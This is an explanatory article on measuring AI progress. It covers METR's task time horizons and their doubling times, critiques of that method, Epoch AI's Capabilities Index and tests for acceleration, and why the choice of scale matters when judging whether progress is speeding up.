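Checking developers' estimates of their own speed requires having them do some work without AI. METR has proposed shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It has also proposed letting researchers choose the tasks, so that participants can't withhold any. Another of its suggestions is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then take it away from some of them at random. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would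 give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep it. People might answer more carefully if they knew they could lose access.

A company could combine these methods with its regular surveys. Every few months, a random sample of staff would estimate how much AI speeds up a set of tasks, then do the tasks, with a coin flip deciding whether they used AI for each one. If they estimated a speedup of 3 times and the recorded times showed 2, the company could reduce its other survey estimates for similar work by a third. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever the tools changed, and tell staff the results so they could improve their next estimates.

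## METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, comes from testing AI models directly instead of relying on self-estimates. METR has published results for models going back to 2019, so an observer can check whether time horizons have started growing faster.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file of commands from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task starts with a program that tests trading strategies, and the goal is to make it run 30 times faster.

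METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An ordinary mean would give lengths about 25 percent greater. If nobody has completed a task under these conditions, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

The models then get the same instructions, along with software that lets them write and run code. Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The time a model takes doesn't count toward its horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

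Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the ratio t/h, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from four to eight. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives the 80 percent horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

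Suppose a model passes 81 percent of 15-minute tasks, 48 percent of one-hour tasks and 21 percent of four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results closely.

| Task length | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The model's 50 percent horizon is one hour and its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80 percent horizon would be under four minutes, but the 50 percent horizon would still be one hour. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

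A 50 percent success rate can hide very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) a year.

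| Version | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Up to late 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

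METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure combines their old results with new results for later models.

On the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days, and the new tasks alone made the trend steeper. They lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

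By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the expanded set too. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May with a warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It then built harder tasks for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

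Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. The 2025 paper projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. From a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach 167 hours around September 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubles every seven months. METR is wary of extrapolating this far because people usually do month-long work with colleagues, and the tasks in its earlier sets were self-contained.

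### One change of slope or a continuing rise

In the three Time Horizon 1.1 figures, the doubling time gets shorter the later the starting year. Steady acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could a single change of pace. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that. The average doubling time through the end of 2025 would be 6.2 months from the start of 2019, 4.8 from the start of 2023 and 4.0 from the start of 2024, because each later start leaves out more of the slow period.

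Comparing separate periods avoids this problem. The following averages use METR's horizons for four models on the expanded task set.

| From | To | Horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes | Almost no growth |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |

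The pace hardly changed between the last two periods, and it is close to the 110 days in the November 2026 update. The 89-day figure is lower partly because its fit begins in 2024, just before a steep climb. GPT-4o, released in May of that year, still had a horizon of only five or six minutes. The evidence therefore favours one change, around the start of 2024, from a doubling time of about seven months to one of about four. Growth on a logarithmic scale hasn't clearly kept accelerating since then.

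Part of that change may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the pace appeared to jump.

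The easy stretch can't explain the growth in 2025, when horizons were already past it and still doubled about every four months, faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. That earlier trend began with models whose horizons were well below two minutes. Those horizons depend on a separate set of very short tasks, and joining the two sets may have created some of the bend in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

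A continuing rise also remains possible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four curves fitted METR's results equally well, including an exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve and one that levels off, but that their forecasts differed greatly. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while one of the faster curves reached it between mid-2028 and early 2032.

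There is also a theoretical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point. METR (2026) accepts that an AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. The doubling time would have to shrink before AGI arrived, but METR has little data on when or how fast this would happen. It notes that in one forecasting model, changing the assumptions about this shifts the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

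Comparing horizons from different versions can suggest a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the longest horizon measured in November was 27 hours, a doubling time of about eight months. But METR measured the two on different tasks, and the February figure was very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative, but the 27 hours measured in November is close to the January median.

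### An S-curve that had supposedly turned

Newer models offer a test of the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026, which has its inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value in that month. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. The fitted curve typically missed the measured horizons by only about five minutes, so its value in June must have been roughly between those two figures. That puts the ceiling somewhere between three hours and a little over four and a half.

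On 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues, METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. Ge and colleagues didn't include it among the 15 models they used. The estimate's confidence interval began at 1 hour 50 minutes, so the result couldn't refute the curve on its own.

Later models make the curve very hard to defend. METR measured them on new tasks, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about seven hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is well above that, though its confidence interval extends below seven hours. The 27-hour horizon reported in November is almost four times the adjusted ceiling, and the change of tasks is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

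Ge and colleagues' other model, which combines two S-curves, is harder to test:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a language model has without training in step-by-step reasoning, "reasoning" is what that training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that set how much each matters. In the fit, the turning point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

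This model can explain a temporary acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, the growth of a single S-curve only slows, and so does the growth of a product of S-curves. But because of the 1 in the brackets, reasoning has almost no effect while it is weak. As reasoning improves, it becomes a new source of growth and can shorten the doubling time for a while.

If the fitted dates are right, reasoning should have begun to contribute less after June 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no sign of this, but only about five months of releases came after June. The result is much weaker evidence against this version than against the simple S-curve.

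METR objects to S-curves because it has seen no slowdown in the growth of time horizons. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

### How precise the horizons are

A single model's horizon can depend heavily on a few results. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve slopes more gently to account for those failures, which also raises the estimated success rate on very long tasks. With the failures removed, the curve drops more steeply, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

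METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are already about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. The 80 percent figure is therefore an especially uncertain guide to which jobs a model can do reliably.

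The measurements of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the range. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

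*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, tested how much these errors affect the trend. METR treats the average time of the successful human attempts as the exact length of a task, whereas the post carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
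| Count failed human attempts as evidence of longer tasks | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on ratios between horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, horizons of one, two and four hours become 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, but they still double at the same rate. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones.

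ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them sooner than the people timed on the easier tasks would have. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR estimates.

### Transformer's criticism and METR's answers

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin suspects that the error is in the opposite direction. He argues that the original benchmark has too many flaws to support any meaningful conclusions, about the trend or anything else. METR didn't comment before publication, but its researchers have addressed most of the same points elsewhere.

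Witkin first objects that the tasks are unlike real work. A program scores them, no other people are involved, the surroundings rarely change, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues had rated the tasks on 16 such features, which they called "messiness". No model had passed more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

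Witkin has a strong case about the level of AI ability. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Messiness lowered the scores but did not clearly slow their growth, at least up to early 2025.

Witkin also objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and used about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed, so someone unlikely to win the speed bonus could earn more by working slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also found that, on problems from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as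 fast as the contractors.

METR agrees that its task times probably exceed what an expert would need in everyday work. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. A company therefore shouldn't expect a model with an eight-hour horizon to replace a day's work by its most experienced engineer.

A third worry is that the answers were in the models' training data. Witkin estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks in HCAST, the largest of the benchmark's three task sets, carry some risk of this. METR counts about 15 percent of the expanded set as public, and found that leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50 percent horizons by no more than 10 percent. Opus 4.6 was the exception, falling from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public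 tasks. METR suspects the horizon fell because the model is very good at optimisation problems, which make up several of the public tasks.

Witkin's argument about the longest tasks matters most for acceleration. Witkin expects specialists to be only slightly faster than METR's contractors on short tasks but much faster on long ones. If so, a horizon that seems to have grown from one hour to 16 hours has grown by a smaller factor, and the true doubling time is longer than it appears.

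By a rough calculation, a fourfold gap in speed on the longest tasks would leave most of the measured acceleration, and an eighteenfold gap would remove nearly all of it. If specialists are no faster on one-minute tasks but four times as fast on 16-hour tasks, and the gap widens steadily in between, the 9.9 doublings from one minute to 16 hours become the 7.9 doublings from one minute to four hours. Each doubling that METR measures would then represent 0.8 of a real one, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.5 months. If specialists were 18 times as fast on 16-hour tasks, it would become 6.2 months. The older seven-month figure would hardly change, because METR mostly used tasks of under a minute to measure models from before 2023.

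The true gap is probably well below 18, because that figure comes from engineers working on code they already maintained. But METR can't settle the question with its January 2026 data, because it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest take. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. Timing more specialists on long tasks would help more than fitting a better curve.

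### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update also covers work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

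These abilities matter for AI research because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking before they can run an experiment. They are also harder to train through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts. A computer can check a program or a mathematical answer at once, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was well chosen. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

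Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The test of designing evaluations can't measure how quickly, because a model that has become much better but still produces nothing useful gets the same result as before. METR could learn more if its researchers graded the designs on a finer scale or recorded how much work each design would need before they could use it.

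Horizons vary widely by subject, even among tasks with checkable answers. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours for software. Real assignments also differ from test tasks, and OpenAI's agents have failed at many research jobs far shorter than the horizons in METR's update.

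Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research. For now, the four-month doubling time applies mainly to self-contained technical tasks with checkable answers.

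## Epoch AI's test for acceleration in four indexes

METR's doubling time seems to have shortened around the start of 2024, but METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and its way of measuring may have produced part of the change. Epoch AI therefore looked for a similar change in several measures. Its April 2026 report is a good example of how to test a claim of acceleration, because Epoch AI compared steady and accelerating curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to.

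### How the ECI turns many scores into one

One of the measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that solve nearly all of its problems, or between models that solve none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models. Both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable.

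The index links such tests through the models that took more than one. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test put all three tests on the same scale. The 2025 paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The formula is a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

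C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50 percent. The estimates of C for every model, and of D and α for every benchmark, are the values that best fit all the known scores.

Adding 10 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as is the size of a point. Epoch fixes both by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those two models and two benchmarks from Epoch AI's *Methodology* can illustrate the formula. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles, and both have a difficulty of 145.4.

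| Model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ECI 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5, ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

For GPT-5 on ARC-AGI, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.97, and the curve converts that to 72 percent. The same 20-point difference in ECI adds 36 percentage points on one benchmark and 68 on the other.

A sudden rise on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of acceleration. If models gain a steady 14 ECI points a year, from 116 to 130, 144 and 158, their expected scores on ARC-AGI are about 0, 4, 43 and 93 percent. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would see progress speed up sharply in the third year, even though the ECI rose at a constant rate.

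The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force capability to follow any particular curve over time. On the ECI, steady progress is a straight line and acceleration is an increase in slope. Comparing slopes is valid only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is open to dispute.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher on software (167). A high ECI also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard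 Epoch expects of an employee.

Developers could also inflate the index by training their models for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which AI companies had published results with benchmarks for which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, measured on the paper's original scale. That is less than three months of progress at the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, and the difference could be due to chance.

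### Eight curves and a forecasting contest

Besides the ECI, the April study used the logarithm of METR's time horizon and two indexes of its own. One combines results from several sets of mathematics problems, including FrontierMath and a mock version of an American competition for strong school students. The other covers only the second version of WeirdML. Both apply the ECI's logistic curve to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

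Epoch fitted eight curves to each index, where y is the level of the index and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two straight lines | Can change once, with a jump |
| Line with at most one bend | One line, or two that meet | Can change once, without a jump |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises by less and less each year |
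| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already a logarithm here, even the quadratic means faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon itself.

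A flexible curve almost always fits old data at least as well as a simple one. The quadratic, for example, becomes a straight line when c is zero, so its best fit can never be worse than the line's. But a curve that bends to follow noise in the early results will usually predict later ones badly, so Epoch tested each curve on results that hadn't been used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and used them to predict the later ones. It then added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data.

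Epoch measured the errors over several periods, from the next model to a year ahead, but chose six months as its main test beforehand, which kept it from later picking whichever period favoured acceleration. A shorter period would hardly test a forecast, and the data didn't go back far enough for a much longer one.

The pace of releases can also distort a trend. A company that publishes five small updates instead of one large one adds five points to the chart without making more progress. The study therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two gave every day a value so that months with many releases wouldn't count for more. The main conclusions were the same each time.

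To test how secure each winner was, Epoch repeated the comparison after leaving out single results or blocks of 10 percent of the data. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Hiding later results can't remove all hindsight. Epoch chose its list of curves in 2026, after reasoning models had succeeded. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to give those models a separate line. The comparison is good evidence about which curve describes the period, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

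### Three indexes sped up and one did not

The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the older trend, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep, so the gap kept growing instead of being a one-off gain.

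Several other curves with a rising pace predicted each index almost as well. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that the pace of these indexes was not constant than it gives about what the new pace is or whether it is still rising.

The three results are also not independent confirmations of acceleration. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list for the ECI include FrontierMath and the mock competition, which are also in the mathematics index. METR's tasks are separate, but they too are weighted towards technical work with checkable answers. AI companies have prioritised such work, and Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

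A single straight line best predicted scores on the WeirdML index. Epoch suggests that the test's unusual conditions may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their recent training on this kind of work. But the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily fail to show up. The result is a reason to doubt that every ability sped up, but it isn't strong evidence that this one didn't.

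### What changed with reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Given a hard equation, it may try one method, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch says its split between reasoning and other models stands in for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Models began to produce reasoning text, developers used much more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and models used more computing power for each answer. These changes are hard to separate because reinforcement learning encourages longer reasoning when that leads to more correct answers, and longer reasoning uses more computing power. Measuring their separate effects would require models with only one of the changes, and a chart of the leading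 releases doesn't include any.

The timing doesn't perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models either. When Ho and colleagues used a computer to place a single bend in the trend, the bend fell in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before that month and 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40 percent, and Epoch AI dated that change to October 2024.

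Scores that Epoch AI published with a newer analysis, based on data from 1 September 2026, suggest why the bend came so early. These are three of the leading models without reasoning:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |

The best score among these models hardly moved in the first year and rose by 11 points in the second. The published pace for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, is an average of those two years. In the second year, non-reasoning models improved almost as fast as reasoning models have since.

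The flat first year probably reflects GPT-4's unusual strength more than the industry's pace. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. A trend line that starts with such an exceptional model will look flatter than one that starts earlier. The analysis that found 8 points a year used data from December 2021 onward, though Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

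The evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused all of the acceleration. Some of the rise began before these models were released, and the measured size of the acceleration depends on the start date used for the older trend.

### How quickly the method finds a planted acceleration

Ho and colleagues simulated data with a known pace of progress to check how reliable a test for acceleration is, because nobody knows the true pace in real data. In a typical simulation, capability rose at a constant rate from 2020 and then twice as fast from the start of 2027, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate throughout. It had 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and its capability included some random noise.

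The researchers then used only the resulting scores, as they would have to in reality. They estimated every model's capability and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, using a computer to find the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steep enough relative to the slope before it.

| What the simulations varied | Result |
|---|---|
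| Pace doubles in all models, moderate noise | Detected within 2–3 months |
| Noise raised from half the moderate level to four times that level | Detection takes 4.1 times as long on average |
| All models speed up, instead of a quarter of them | Detection is 27% faster |
| Pace rises fourfold or eightfold instead of doubling | Little difference |
| No acceleration at all | False alarm in 38% of cases on average |

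The false-alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and on how long the researchers had been watching. Suppose the pace doubles in 20 of 100 simulated histories and the method detects every doubling. At the average false-alarm rate, it also raises about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40 percent of its alarms are correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and they think better statistical methods could reduce the errors.

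On the real scores, the same procedure gave a rise in pace from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just below their threshold of 2, so the method would not have detected an acceleration. A factor so close to the threshold is still evidence of acceleration, particularly alongside Epoch's later contest, but with these false-alarm rates it would not be enough by itself.

Even a real change of pace can have modest effects at first. Ho and colleagues extended the straight-line trend from September 2024 and compared it with the next year's models. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just as reasoning models were arriving, but the line was only slightly too low.

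### One step up or a continuing rise

In the September 2026 data, the pace since the first reasoning models is 14 points a year, 2.3 times the earlier pace of 6 points a year. Epoch AI describes progress since those models as linear. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's figure.

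Reasoning models' scores should follow a straight line over time if the pace of progress rose once and then stayed constant, and curve upward if it is still rising. The published scores allow a rough check, but the result depends on which model is counted as the first reasoning model.

| Starting model | Pace up to GPT-5, August 2025 | Pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |
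| o1, December 2024 | 11.5 points a year | 14.9 points a year |

The pace didn't change at all when measured from o1-mini, but it rose by almost a third when measured from o1, which came three months later. The difference comes from a 6-point gap between the two models' scores, and o1-mini's score has an uncertainty of several points. Epoch's line uses all 13 record-setting reasoning models, so it depends less on any single one, but 13 data points over 21 months can't rule out a gentle curve.

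More time would make it much easier to tell a steadily rising pace from a constant one. Suppose the pace has been rising evenly, from 6 points a year in the middle of the older period to 14 in the middle of the newer one. It would have reached about 19 by June 2026. The best model would then score about 4 points higher by January 2027, and 8 points higher by June 2027, than it would at a constant 14 points a year.

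Observers can check for acceleration against Epoch's published forecast. If the straight line continues, a record-setting model should score about 168 if released in mid-November 2026 and 170 if released at the start of January 2027. The 90 percent range for January is 166 to 176, so a model 4 points above the line would still fall within it. Even if the pace had doubled in June 2026, a typical record-setting model would have taken about five months to exceed the range. Several consecutive records near the top of the range would be an earlier sign of acceleration than one model above it.

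The first result since then, GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, fits the line and is inside the forecast range for any date from the start of September to late December. The comparison is approximate because Epoch recalculates all scores when it adds data, and in November it also changed the index's statistical method, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had an ECI of 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison with Astra. Comparing a new model with the forecast without first recalculating the old scores in the same way could make a revision of the index look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

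A second break would be harder to interpret. If another technique made the line steeper in 2027, as reasoning models apparently did in 2024, each change could be a single step even though the pace had risen over the whole period. Observers would then need to know whether such steps were becoming more frequent, but two breaks would give them only one interval to measure.

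## The same models on different scales

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A chart of the leading models' ECI scores is nearly straight, with one bend in 2024. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from three and a half minutes to about three and a half hours, which curves sharply upward on a linear axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that these are essentially the same picture of AI progress on different scales, and that neither scale measures AI capability itself.

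### What "faster" requires of a scale

An ordinal scale only ranks things. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths exam and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that the first is 50 percent better, because marks aren't amounts of mathematical ability.

An interval scale also has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But zero degrees Celsius is a convention, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has equal steps and a true zero, so statements about doubling make sense too.

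Suppose somebody takes the temperature of an oven three times, a minute apart.

| Scale | Readings | Rise in each minute |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20 |
| Fahrenheit | 50, 68, 104 | 18, 36 |
| Kelvin | 283, 293, 313 | 10, 20 |

The second rise is twice the first on every scale, so the warming sped up. The readings double only in Celsius, and only because of where its zero is.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has the form f(x) = ax + b, with a above zero. Such a conversion multiplies every gap by a, so it never changes which gap is larger, but other conversions can. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, with gains of 300 and 500. Taking square roots gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, with gains of 1.3 and 1.0. The third model is the best on all three scales, but progress is steady on the original scale, speeds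 up on the squared scale and slows down on the square-root scale. Any scale that preserves the models' order shows which is best, but judging whether progress is accelerating requires a scale on which equal gaps represent equal improvements.

### One version against all earlier AI

Lewis tests the time horizon with two Anthropic models released about three months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes (METR's January estimate was 320), and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes' worth of it, more than the 293 added by all progress from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5.

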